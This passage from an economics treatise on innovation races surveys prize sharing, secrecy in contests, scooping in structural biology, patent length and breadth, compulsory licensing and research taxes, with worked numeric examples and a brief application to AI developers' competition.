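The payment turns a winner-take-all prize into a 70/30 split, but the right split differs from race to race. Someone has to estimate what each place was worth, and the losers have an incentive to exaggerate. The rule also depends on the winner's reward being equal to the invention's value to society. If society gains much more than the winner does, the racers may already be spending too little, and the payment would reduce their spending further.

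*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) studies researchers who learn from one another's results and can give up. If the losers gain too much from a discovery, they leave the work to others and abandon projects too early. If a discovery hurts them, they keep working on failing projects for fear that someone else will succeed. Efficiency depends on what the losers receive and on the opportunity cost of the research, but not on what the winner receives. Neither winner-take-all nor equal sharing is efficient.

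### Keeping successes secret until the end

A sponsor must also decide whether to announce a success while the contest is still running. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations, and contestants could not be sure this was possible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies such contests, in which the sponsor wants one success and every failure makes the goal look less achievable.

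Take two racers who can each make two attempts. The prize is 40, an attempt costs 6, and there is an 80% chance that the goal is possible. If it is, each attempt succeeds 75% of the time. Suppose first that the contest is winner-take-all and the sponsor announces every result. If both racers fail on their first attempt, they think there is only a 20% chance that the goal is possible. Another attempt then brings in 3.75 on average, less than the 6 it costs, so both give up.

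Suppose the sponsor keeps the results secret until the end and divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeds. A racer who has failed once doesn't know how its rival did. There is a 37.5% chance that the rival has succeeded, in which case the goal is certainly possible and half the prize is still available. That possibility makes a second attempt worth about 5.6, and the chance that both have failed adds 2.3. The total is about 8, so the racer tries again.

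Neither change works alone. If the sponsor hides the results but keeps winner-take-all, a racer who has failed knows its rival may already have won the whole prize, so a second attempt is worth only 2.3. If the sponsor shares the prize but announces the results, two racers who have both failed will know it and give up as before. If only one succeeds, the other will try to copy it for half the prize, which doesn't benefit the sponsor.

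In the general version, racers work continuously for as long as they like. Let w be the prize, c the cost of a month's work, N the number of racers and λ the monthly rate at which a racer succeeds if the goal is possible. Halac and colleagues compare contests in which an earlier finisher never gets less than a later one, and find that:

- if λw/2 < c, the sponsor should announce successes at once and give everything to the first finisher;
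- if λw/N > c, it should keep successes secret and share the prize equally;
- in between, it should share the prize equally and announce only when a certain number of racers have succeeded.

The sponsor should stay silent until n racers have succeeded, where n is the largest number for which λw/n is at least c. Suppose there are five racers, the prize w is 100 and λ is 0.2. If the cost c of a month's work is 12, winner-take-all is best. If it is 3, secrecy with equal sharing is best. If it is 6, the sponsor should stay silent until three racers have succeeded, because after that nobody would want to continue for a smaller share.

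"Best" here means most likely to produce a success, whatever the racers spend. In the example with two attempts, secret sharing raises the chance of success from 75% to about 80%. It also adds 4.8 to the racers' expected costs, partly because some keep working after a rival has succeeded. The change is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than about 102 to society, or two and a half times the prize.

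Halac and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a planner who counts the cost of effort. Secret sharing can be better when the available prize is far below the value of the innovation, as it may be for a medical discovery. If the prize equals the full value, a publicly announced winner-take-all contest is efficient. But finishing sooner has no value in their model, so nobody can go too fast. Secret sharing therefore helps when racers give up too early, and it could make an already wasteful race worse.

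### How luck changes the best split

In the spending formula, a sponsor with a fixed budget gets the most effort from a winner-take-all prize. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) shows that this depends on the kind of luck. In its model, each contestant's result is its effort plus a random amount, and the sponsor pays according to rank.

When luck is "light-tailed", meaning results far from the average are very rare, the leaders tend to finish close together. A little more effort could easily decide who comes first, so a single large prize encourages the most effort. When luck is "heavy-tailed", meaning such results are fairly common, as with book sales, the winner is often so far ahead that extra effort by the others would not have mattered. Contestants further down are still close together, so prizes for lower places do more to encourage effort.

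In the extreme case, which includes the power laws that describe city sizes and many incomes, the sponsor gets the most effort by giving equal prizes to everyone but the last contestant, who gets nothing. For one such distribution with ten contestants, the reward for a little extra effort is five times as large with nine equal prizes as with one, according to Drugov and Ryvkin's formula. For less extreme distributions, the best number of equal prizes lies between these two, and in two of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples with ten contestants it is between three and five.

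A sponsor trying to reduce wasteful spending could increase it by replacing one large prize with several smaller ones if luck in the field is heavy-tailed. The usual spending formula would not show this increase, because it corresponds to light-tailed luck. With either kind of luck, however, moving money from first place to last always lowers effort, and so does narrowing the gap between the prizes when there are only two racers.

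Researchers can also choose how much risk to take, for instance by picking a safe method or a long shot. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find that when contestants can choose any gamble that leaves their average result unchanged, winner-take-all draws out at least as much effort as any other split. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, every split that gives the last contestant nothing produces the same effort. Splitting the prize would then reduce effort only if the last contestant also got a share, though it could still affect how much risk people take. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which more unequal prizes led to more widely spread results.

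### Experiments with single and shared prizes

*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports a test of two prize structures in a real software contest in Mexico, held with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. The 184 people who signed up, alone or in teams, had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories get access to good medical equipment. Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly divided the entrants into two groups, each competing for $15,000 in prizes. In one group, the best entry won the full amount. In the other, the top four entries won $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six won $600 each.

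In each group, about a third of entrants submitted a project. Six industry experts ranked the winner-take-all entries almost 25% higher for novelty, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the prizes had no effect. Those entries also ranked somewhat higher overall, though this could easily have been chance. Teams were 23 percentage points more likely to submit a project under winner-take-all, while individuals were 6 points less likely. Entrants in both groups, including the winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes.

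The novelty result fits the idea that a single large prize encourages people to take risks. But the result rests on only 42 projects, and novelty was the only one of five judging criteria on which the groups clearly differed. Graff Zivin and Lyons did not measure how much time or money each entrant spent, so the experiment cannot show whether sharing reduced waste. Entrants also competed to produce the best work by a deadline, so nobody could win by finishing early.

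*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) reports a laboratory test of Halac and colleagues' theory that measured spending more directly. The 56 subjects, mostly students in Alaska, decided whether to draw a poker chip from a bag. A green chip was a success worth up to $40, and a subject who did not draw received $6. There was a 20% chance that the bag contained no green chips. Each contest had two players and two rounds, and every subject made choices under all four combinations of single or shared prizes and public or secret results.

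The theory predicted behavior well when a draw from a good bag had a 75% chance of success, as in the example above. Subjects who had failed in the first round were 60 percentage points more likely to try again when the prize was shared and results were secret than when the winner took everything, results were public, and both players had failed. When the prize was shared and results were public, many subjects copied a successful rival. Those who had failed were 59 points more likely to draw again if their rival had succeeded than if their rival had also failed.

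Other results did not fit the theory. Secrecy encouraged second attempts even under winner-take-all, where in theory it should discourage them. And when a draw from a good bag had only a 25% chance of success, public winner-take-all should have produced more second attempts than secret sharing, but the two produced about the same number. The second result is only weak evidence against the theory, because the predicted difference depends on a few cents. A second draw was worth about $6.06 under public winner-take-all and $5.86 under secret sharing, compared with $6 for not drawing.

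Deck and Kimbrough conclude that secret sharing encourages the most innovation. Their clearest warning for a race that is already wasteful is about public sharing, which gave subjects a reason to pay for successes the sponsor no longer needed. The experiment cannot show how prizes affect quality or novelty, since all green chips are equivalent.

### Second place in science

Scientists are "scooped" when someone else publishes their discovery first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much scientists lose when this happens in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists in this field upload their results to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had finished work on the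 same molecule without seeing each other's results. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

The scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44% of the pair's total. If citations were the whole reward, this would be a 56/44 split, and by the spending formula each of two racers would spend 3 instead of 25 on a prize of 100. But the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards is probably larger. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, or 34% fewer if they were early in their careers. The comparison also includes only losers who had already finished. A team that learns of a rival's paper before finishing may give up, or spend another year or more adding to its project.

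Scientists think second place is much worse than it is. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner's. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, but in the data it was about 3%. People spend according to the rewards they expect. A 59% penalty implies a split of about 71/29, at which each racer would spend more than 10, over three times as much as at the actual split. Publishing the true figures might therefore reduce spending in some races without changing the rewards.

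In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this competition leads to careless work. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project produces a better result but is more likely to be scooped. Scientists rush more when the gap between the rewards for finishing first and second is larger. Important projects attract the most rivals, so they should be the most rushed.

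The data fit this. Hill and Stein predicted each structure's importance from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Teams finished the more important structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first, which suggests that the lower quality is not only due to important proteins being harder to work on. In a survey experiment, structural biologists who imagined a more competitive project also planned slightly fewer quality checks, and scientists in most other fields responded similarly.

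Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the experiment from the start. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The higher figures count all of the roughly 54,000 repeated structures, but only about 20,000 of them improved on the original. The lower end, around $2 billion to $3 billion, is therefore a better estimate of what scientists spent correcting rushed work. Even that may be too high, since some of the repeats might have happened without a race.

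Neither study experimentally changed the reward for second place. The strongest evidence that a smaller gap between the rewards would help comes from the government-funded groups, but those groups differed from university laboratories in their goals as well as their rewards. Hill and Stein do not recommend less competition, because competition may also make scientists work harder and share results sooner.

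Some journals have tried to make second place more valuable. In 2017 the editors of *eLife* said that they would not penalise a paper because a similar one had appeared a few weeks or months earlier, and *PLOS Biology* announced a policy of protecting scooped authors the following year. Such policies address an important part of the problem. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journals, the citation gap between winning and scooped papers shrank from 21% to 4%, which suggests that most of the penalty comes from ending up in a less prominent journal. But a few journals can do little if the others still reject scooped papers, and editors don't control whom other scientists cite. Well-known laboratories that scooped obscure ones received 65% of the pair's citations, while obscure laboratories that scooped well-known ones received only 46%.

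Structural biologists once had a different solution: ending the race early. Growing a crystal of the protein was the hardest and least predictable step, and by custom, once one team announced a crystal, other teams left that protein alone. In Hill and Stein's model, stopping the race there gives the best result, because several teams compete while success is uncertain and the winner can then work carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, and structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

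## Narrowing patents and requiring licences

Lawmakers control the rewards of a race less directly than a contest sponsor does, but they can change how long a patent lasts and how much it covers. The patent's length sets how many years the winner earns extra profit. Its breadth, meaning how different a rival's product must be to avoid infringing the patent, affects how much the winner earns each year and whether the loser can sell anything. A government can also impose a compulsory licence, which requires the patent holder to let others use the invention for a set payment.

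### Long and narrow, or short and broad

Two patents can fund the same research but cost buyers very different amounts. In *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, Gilbert and Shapiro (1990) treated a patent's breadth as the power to raise the price. They found conditions under which patents should last forever, with breadth adjusted to give the inventor the required reward.

The earlier pricing example, with a unit cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 6, shows why this can make sense. Suppose the research cost 32. With a broad patent, the inventor earns 16 a year and recovers the cost in two years, while the deadweight loss is 8 a year, or 16 in all. If the patent is so narrow that the inventor can charge only 3, the inventor earns 7 a year and takes just over four and a half years to recover the cost, but the deadweight loss is 0.5 a year, or about 2.3 in all. A price slightly above cost brings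 in profit and drives away few buyers, while each further increase adds less profit and drives away buyers who valued the product more.

Gallini reached the opposite conclusion in 1992 by asking how a narrow patent lowers the price. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, explain that Gilbert and Shapiro had in mind something like a regulator lowering it. In Gallini's model, rivals lower the price by inventing around the patent, and the patent's breadth is the cost of doing so. A longer patent gives rivals more time to recover that cost, so it attracts more imitation.

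Suppose inventing around the patent costs 20 and two sellers would each earn about 7.1 a year. If the patent lasts two years, an imitator would earn about 14.2, so it stays out and the inventor earns 32. If the patent lasts four and a half years, the imitator can earn 32, so it enters, and the inventor still earns only 32. The deadweight loss is smaller each year but lasts longer, and still comes to 16. The imitator has also spent 20 on another version of something the public already had. Gallini therefore favoured patents broad enough to keep imitators out and just long enough to pay for the research.

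Licensing can reverse the result again. As Maurer and Scotchmer argued, a patent holder would rather license a rival than have it spend money on imitation. Suppose a narrower patent lasts two years and three months and costs only 9 to invent around. The inventor licenses one firm for a fee equal to that firm's profit and collects 32 in total. A third seller would earn only the 9 that imitation costs, so it has no reason to enter.

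| Patent | Cost of inventing around it | Price | Total deadweight loss | Spent on imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, no imitation | 20 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Four and a half years, one imitator | 20 | 4.7 | 16 | 20 |
| Two years and three months, one licensee | 9 | 4.7 | 8 | 0 |

The inventor recovers 32 in every row, but the result in the last row depends on the threat of further imitators. Gallini and Scotchmer note that if only one firm could imitate the product, the patent holder could charge it a high royalty on each unit. This would keep the price at the monopoly level, and the two firms could share the profit.

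The best combination of patent length and breadth also depends on how buyers respond to higher prices. Klemperer (1990), in *How Broad Should the Scope of Patent Protection Be?*, points out that some go without the product, while others settle for a cheaper, unpatented version they like less. A broader patent lets the holder charge more, so more people may go without, but it keeps close substitutes off the market, so fewer people settle for a poor one. A short, broad patent may therefore suit a medicine that nearly every patient will buy even at a high price, while a long, narrow one may suit a gadget that many people would give up if it became expensive.

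Economists have not settled how broad patents should be. In *Patent Length and Breadth as Policy Instruments*, Meller (2022) reviewed ten years of models and found that the best breadth was the narrowest possible in some, the broadest possible in others and somewhere in between in the rest.

### What a narrower patent does to a race

These comparisons hold the inventor's reward fixed. A long, narrow patent may be better for buyers, but if the winner still gets 32 and the loser nothing, firms have as much reason to race as before. To slow them down, lawmakers must reduce the winner's reward or leave something for the loser.

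Suppose a patent is worth 100 and two firms race for it. By the spending formula, each spends 25 and can expect a profit of 25. If lawmakers halve the patent's length, the winner gets 50 and the loser gets nothing, so each firm spends 12.5 and can expect a profit of 12.5. Suppose they narrow the patent instead, so that the winner gets 60 and the loser can earn 15 from a different version, after design costs. Winning is then worth 45 more than losing, so each firm spends about 11 and can expect a profit of about 26.

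Narrowing the patent therefore cuts spending slightly more than halving its length does, but leaves the firms' expected profit almost unchanged. If each firm also had to pay 20 for a laboratory before starting, both would still race for the narrower patent, but only one would race for the shorter patent. Which patent is better then depends on how much the second laboratory would add.

*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives an example in which two firms each choose how hard to work. If the winner gets the full social value of the invention and the loser gets nothing, each firm puts in about twice the best level of effort. By Doraszelski's formula, the firms put in the best level if the winner gets about 49% of that value and the loser nothing, or if the winner gets about 62% and the loser 22%. Their expected profit is more than twice as high under the second split.

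Lawmakers can also weaken a patent too much. In Doraszelski's model, if the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, each firm does little more than half the research that would be best for the two together. When the two firms together capture the invention's whole value, they do too much research if still being in the race is worth more than the loser's reward. They do too little if it is worth less, in which case each firm would rather its rival finished first.

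*Patent Races and Optimal Patent Breadth and Length* (Denicolò, 1996) extends the choice between patent length and breadth to races among many firms. According to the summary in *Incentives in R&D markets* (Meller, 2023), patents should be narrow and last for ever if each extra step of breadth adds less to the incentive to innovate, and does more harm to society, than the step before. Patents should be short and as broad as possible if each step adds more incentive and does less harm than the one before.

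Denicolò's rule of thumb is that broad, short patents are more likely to be best when competition in the product market is inefficient. A narrow patent lets in rivals who may lower the price, but this does little good if they spend heavily on imitation or have much higher production costs.

### How much progress a winner must show

Lawmakers can also change how far an invention must be developed before it can be patented. A drug company can patent a drug before proving that it is safe and effective, so the race for the patent may end years before the public benefits. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, ask how much progress the winner should have to show and how large the prize should be.

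In one model of a patent race, two firms work through several stages of development, and each can see how far the other has got. The first to reach a chosen stage gets the exclusive right to continue, and collects the prize when it finishes the last stage. Granting this right early avoids duplicated work, but the winner then tends to slow down because it no longer has a rival. Granting it later keeps both firms working hard for longer, but they duplicate more work.

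The best choice depends on what the prize costs society, through monopoly prices or the taxes that pay for it. The table gives the rules that maximise total benefits minus costs in one five-stage version. The prize is a share of the invention's social value.

| Social cost per unit of prize | Two equally efficient firms | One firm with twice the other's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No race, prize of 100% | No race, prize of 100% |
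| 0.1 | No race, prize of 34% | Race to stage 5, prize of 20% |
| 0.25 | Race to stage 5, prize of 10% | Race to stage 4, prize of 16% |
| 0.4 | Race to stage 5, prize of 10% | Race to stage 3, prize of 12% |
| 1.0 | Race to stage 5, prize of 8% | Race to stage 3, prize of 10% |

"No race" means giving the project to one firm at random before either has done any work. This is best if the prize costs society nothing, because a firm that will receive the full social value has the right incentive to hurry. When prizes are costly, Judd and colleagues prefer a small prize, with competition making the firms work. The monopoly in the pricing example causes half a unit of deadweight loss per unit of profit, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

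A race can also filter out a less efficient firm, which is unlikely to stay lucky for five stages. But if the more efficient firm gets far ahead, both may reduce their effort. When the prize is costly and the firms are unequal, ending the race at an earlier stage keeps the weaker firm close enough to push the stronger one. A planner who cares only about consumers and ignores the firms' research costs chooses smaller prizes and usually ends the race later.

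Granting patents at an earlier stage may shift the wasteful race to that stage instead of preventing it. In a model with one race for a basic invention and another for its application, Denicolò found that giving the first inventor more of the profit might only encourage a wasteful first race and leave too little research in the second. An early patent holder can also block other people's improvements. Gallini and Scotchmer recount that James Watt refused to license his steam engine patents to people who wanted to improve the engine, and that a flood of inventions followed when the patents expired in 1800.

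### How a compulsory licence works

A compulsory licence keeps the patent in force but takes away the holder's right to refuse other users. World Trade Organization rules generally allow governments to impose one after talks about a voluntary licence have failed, or without talks in an emergency. Brazil and Thailand have used compulsory licences to produce HIV drugs. A court or regulator may also require a dominant firm to license its patents in competition cases.

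None of these triggers depends on whether there was a race. A licence meant to discourage racing would need its own trigger, such as a patent examiner finding that two firms had filed for the same invention within 18 months. The rule could affect firms' spending only if they knew about it before they started.

The two firms can negotiate the royalty, with a court or agency deciding if they can't agree, or the government can publish a rate in advance. Suppose a monopoly on the invention is worth 100, but if the loser gets a licence, each firm earns 40 from sales. If the loser pays the winner a fixed royalty of 10, the winner ends up with 50 and the loser with 30. The gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs falls from 100 to 20, and each firm's spending on the race falls from 25 to 5. With a royalty of 20, the payoffs are 60 and 20, and each firm spends 10.

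| Royalty | Winner receives | Loser receives | Each firm spends | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Raising the royalty by $1 widens the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs by $2, because the loser pays the extra $1 to the winner. A regulator that can estimate the firms' profits can therefore use the royalty to directly control how hard they race. Under an independent invention defence, competition determines the loser's reward instead.

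The example uses a fixed fee, which does not affect how much the licensee sells. A royalty on each unit raises the licensee's costs, and so the price. But Aoki and Small (2003) found in *Compulsory Licensing of Technology and the Essential Facilities Doctrine* that such royalties give a regulator more options than fixed fees, and that some charge per unit is likely to be efficient even though sharing an invention costs nothing extra. Turner and Leiva Bertran (2017) conclude in *Welfare-optimal patent royalties when imitation is costly* that the best royalty may keep imitators out and leave the monopoly in place. If it does not, it should produce two sellers whose combined profit is zero.

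The last choice is who may have a licence. If only firms that took part in the race qualify, the licence attracts entrants, as a second prize does. Suppose three firms race, each then earns 25 from sales, and each loser pays the winner 10. The winner gets 45 and each loser 15, so a racer's expected profit after research spending is about 18, compared with 11 under winner-take-all. If anyone can have a licence, a firm that never raced can also earn 15, so racing adds only about 3 to its expected profit. Open licensing therefore discourages surplus entrants, but every firm may decide to let the others do the research.

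The economist Pankaj Tandon argued for compulsory licences in 1982 because they lower prices for buyers. If any firm can make the product in the pricing example for a royalty of 2 a unit, competition among licensees lowers the price from 6 to 4. The inventor's income falls by a quarter, from 16 a year to 12, but the deadweight loss falls by three quarters, from 8 to 2. If the patent also lasts a third longer, the inventor is no worse off. Tandon found, as Gilbert and Shapiro later did, that patents should last for ever. But the extension makes winning as profitable as before, and competition leaves the licensees with no profit, so firms would race just as hard. To reduce racing, lawmakers would have to extend the patent by less, or not at all.

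### Evidence from German chemicals and Bell Labs

The best evidence on compulsory licensing comes from two occasions when the US government opened large numbers of patents to other firms. Researchers studied how much others invented afterwards. Neither case could show whether compulsory licensing makes firms race less, because the original inventors had finished their work before the government required the licences.

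Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied German and other enemy-owned chemical patents that the United States confiscated during the First World War. From 1919 to 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to American firms. Any genuine American person or company could get a non-exclusive licence on equal terms for a royalty, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* Moser and Voena report that the royalties were below market rates.

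Moser and Voena compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which firms had licensed at least one patent with about 6,900 related fields without licences. After the war, American inventors produced about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field than in the others, an increase of nearly 25% over the average. Their headline estimate is 20%. Firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked promising fields. But French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar increase, and a comparison based on which patents were available for licensing gave a slightly larger effect.

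The licences took eight or nine years to have their full effect. The chemical company Du Pont's own licences increased its inventions about four times as much as licences held by other firms did, which suggests that people learned by making the products. The patents alone often did not give enough information to make a product. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug by following a confiscated German patent.

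The licences do not seem to have discouraged German inventors either. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. This is some evidence against the fear that inventors will give up if others can use their work. But the confiscation was an unusual wartime event, and firms that expected to be forced to license every future invention might behave differently.

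In 1949, the US government sued to break up the Bell telephone company's monopoly on equipment. A 1956 settlement left the company intact but required it to license all its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, count 7,820 of these patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Many came from Bell Labs, the company's research arm, where the transistor was invented.

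Watzinger and colleagues measured later work by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. In the first five years, these citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, old companies, perhaps because small firms had found it harder to negotiate licences. In the version published in 2020, they compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from elsewhere and found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

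Within telecommunications, competitors could use the patented technology for free but had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A licence can reduce the prize spread only if the loser can make and sell the product.

Bell's follow-up work on its patents fell, though by less than other companies' work increased. Watzinger and colleagues attribute the small decline to the regulation of Bell's profits. They also argue that the settlement did not reduce the incentive to innovate in the new industries, because Bell was not active in them. The settlement is therefore a good test of how access to old patents affects newcomers, but a poor guide to what would happen if every winner of a patent race had to license its rivals.

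### When the royalty is too low

If the royalty in the two-firm example is zero, winner and loser both end up with 40, so neither has any reason to finish first. Even a moderate royalty can be too low to sustain research that one firm would have done alone. Suppose an invention costs 55 to develop. A monopoly worth 100 would cover that cost, but with a royalty of 10 the inventor would receive only 50 and lose money. A royalty of 20 would raise the reward to 60 and make the project worthwhile.

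Even when a project is profitable, each firm may wait for the other to invent. If the research costs 30 and the royalty is 10, the inventor makes 20 after costs, but a firm that waits and pays the royalty makes 30. In this example, inventing is more profitable than waiting only if the royalty is more than half the cost of the research.

A regulator therefore needs to know roughly what the research cost, including the cost of failures, and what the licence is worth. Gallini and Scotchmer argue that a main reason for having patents is that firms know these things and governments do not. Once the research has succeeded, a regulator may be tempted to set a low royalty because buyers want low prices. The drug company Merck called Brazil's licence for one of its HIV drugs an "expropriation of intellectual property" and said such licences would hurt patients who needed new treatments. Merck had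 an obvious interest in saying so, but such licences could discourage research if companies expect the same treatment for future drugs.

### Keeping inventions secret

Firms may also avoid the rules by not patenting. With a royalty of 10, the winner in the two-firm example gets 50 from a patent. Suppose it could instead keep the invention secret, earning 100 if the secret holds and 40 if a rival learns it. Even with a one-in-five chance of keeping the secret, it would earn 52 on average, so it would choose secrecy. At a royalty of 20, it would choose secrecy only if that chance were more than one in three. With an ordinary patent worth 100, it would have no reason to take the risk.

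Secrecy also brings back some of the waste that the licence was meant to prevent, because rivals may keep working on a problem that someone has already solved. Patents can also omit important information. The German company BASF left essential details of the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia out of its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

Stronger patents are not always better in models of races with secrecy. In Kwon's model, as described by Meller, broader patents increase investment in research if inventors always patent, but reduce it if they sometimes choose secrecy. Narrowing patents in a field where secrecy is common could therefore increase research spending. *Patent Breadth and Patenting of Intermediate Results in Cumulative Innovation Race* treats breadth as the rate that later inventors pay to license a basic invention. A higher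 rate always encourages the first inventor to disclose its results, but the benefit to society rises and then falls, so an intermediate rate is best.

### Leads that do not depend on patents

A patent licence has little effect if something else keeps rivals out. Gallini and Scotchmer list encryption, trade secrets and network effects among such protections. A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it, and a firm whose product has strong network effects may capture a whole market without a patent.

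Much of AI development fits this description. A leading developer's advantage may rest on computing power, data, unpublished training methods and staff experience. Suppose the lead is worth 100, and a licence to all the leader's patents would raise the loser's payoff from 0 to only 5 and reduce the leader's to 95. The spread between the two payoffs would still be 90, and each of two developers would spend 22.5 instead of 25.

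A stronger rule could make the leader share its trained models or teach rivals its methods. But the leader has little reason to teach well, and the German chemical patents show how long it can take to learn a technology even with the documents in hand. Making a developer share its chips would also take computing capacity away from its own work, whereas any number of firms can use the same invention at once. The payment would therefore have to cover the lost capacity as well as reward the invention.

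## Taxing research or limiting its inputs

Racers must pay for staff and equipment even when their lead has nothing to do with patents. A government can raise these costs with a research tax, which is charged on research spending or on an input such as computing power. It can also limit how much of an input each racer may buy. Both measures take effect before anyone knows who will win, so they can slow races that patent law hardly affects.

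### Charging racers for what they take from rivals

A corrective tax makes people pay for a harm they would otherwise ignore, as a tax on pollution does. In a race, that harm is business stealing. In the earlier entry example, the second laboratory could expect 42 in prize money, of which 18 would otherwise have gone to the first. If the government charges every entrant 18, the second laboratory would expect to lose 6 by entering (42 − 30 − 18), the same amount that society would lose. It therefore stays out, and the first laboratory still enters, with an expected profit of 12.

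The charge of 18 also gives the right result if the two laboratories' approaches are related. A second laboratory using the same approach as the first can expect only 30, which doesn't cover the research cost of 30 plus the charge, so it stays out. One whose approach is as different as possible can expect 50, which leaves a profit of 2, so it enters. Society gains from its entry because it adds 40 at a cost of 30.

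But if the invention is worth 200 to society, a second laboratory working independently adds 48, and the charge keeps it out even though its entry would leave society 18 better off. The right charge is the laboratory's expected prize minus the value it adds, or 42 − 0.24V, where V is the invention's value to society. The charge is 18 when V is 100 and zero when V is 175. Above 175, the laboratory should get a subsidy instead.

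A flat charge can also stop research that has no rival. If the research cost 45, a lone laboratory would expect a profit of 15, and no second laboratory would want to join. A charge of 18 would end the project without preventing any waste. The government could charge only when two teams were pursuing the same result, but it would need to know what each team was working on.

### What to tax

Most research taxes rise with spending, so they affect how hard firms race as well as whether they enter. The table applies the spending formula to two racers competing for a prize of 100.

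| Measure | Each racer's research | Government receives | Each racer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 100% tax on research outlays | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 25% levy on the prize, no deduction for costs | 18.75 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 25% levy on profit, with refunds for losses | 25 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 25% levy on profit, no refunds | 23.1 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Cap of 12.5 on each racer's research | 12.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

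A 100% tax on research spending doubles the cost of a unit of research from 1 to 2, so each racer does half as much. Each still spends 25 in total, but half of that now goes to the government. The racers are no worse off, because each has the same chance of winning as before and spends the same amount.

A 25% levy on the prize raises the same revenue as the outlay tax but slows the race only half as much, because it reduces the prize spread to 75 and leaves the cost of research unchanged. A 50% levy would slow the race as much as the outlay tax, but it would also halve each racer's expected profit, to 12.5. The lower profit is useful if too many firms are racing, because it discourages entry. If the firms are only racing too fast, the outlay tax slows them equally and costs them less.

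A levy on profit does not change how much racers spend on research if they can deduct all their costs and get refunds for losses. With a 25% levy, another unit of research spending costs a racer 0.75 after the deduction, and the racer keeps 0.75 of each unit it expects to win. The cost and the expected gain both fall by a quarter, so the racer stops spending at the same point. A windfall clause is a voluntary levy in which an AI developer promises in advance to give away a share of extremely large profits. Its effect on spending also depends on what the developer may deduct.

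If the tax system does not refund losses, a firm that loses the race bears the full cost of its research, so firms spend slightly less on research. A large company can often deduct the loss from its other profits, but a start-up with no other income cannot, so the same tax may slow the start-up without affecting its larger rival.

An ordinary corporate profit tax therefore does little to slow a race if companies can deduct their spending at once. A US rule called 100% bonus depreciation lets them do this for much of their equipment. Suppose the tax rate is 21% and a company must instead spread the deduction over several years, which makes it worth 15% less. The after-tax cost of equipment then rises by about 4% relative to the after-tax prize. If all research spending went on equipment, each racer would spend 24 instead of 25.

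A cap on research inputs can slow the racers as much as an outlay tax, but it lets them keep the savings, which attracts entrants. In the earlier example where entry cost 15, two racers joined and spent 80 in total. With the cap, a third racer joins because it can expect a profit of about 6, and total spending rises to 82.5. With the outlay tax, only two racers join, and they spend 55 in total, excluding the tax. A government could prevent the extra entry under a cap by selling a fixed number of permits.

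A cap's advantage over a tax is that it keeps research spending from rising with the prize. If the prize doubled to 200, racers paying the 100% tax would go back to spending 25 each on research, while capped racers would stay at 12.5.

### Taxes and subsidies in growth models

Economists have also asked whether to tax or subsidise research as a whole. In many of their models, firms race to improve a product, and the winner takes over the market until someone improves the product again. Later inventors build on each improvement, so buyers benefit from it long after the winner has lost the market. That is a reason to subsidise research, but there is also a reason to tax it, since much of the winner's profit is taken from the previous leader.

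Şener (2008), in *R&D Policies, Endogenous Growth and Scale Effects*, credits Grossman and Helpman with the finding that taxes are best when improvements are very small or very large, and subsidies when they are of medium size. In a basic model of this kind, firms do too little research when

q / ln q < 1 + m/r

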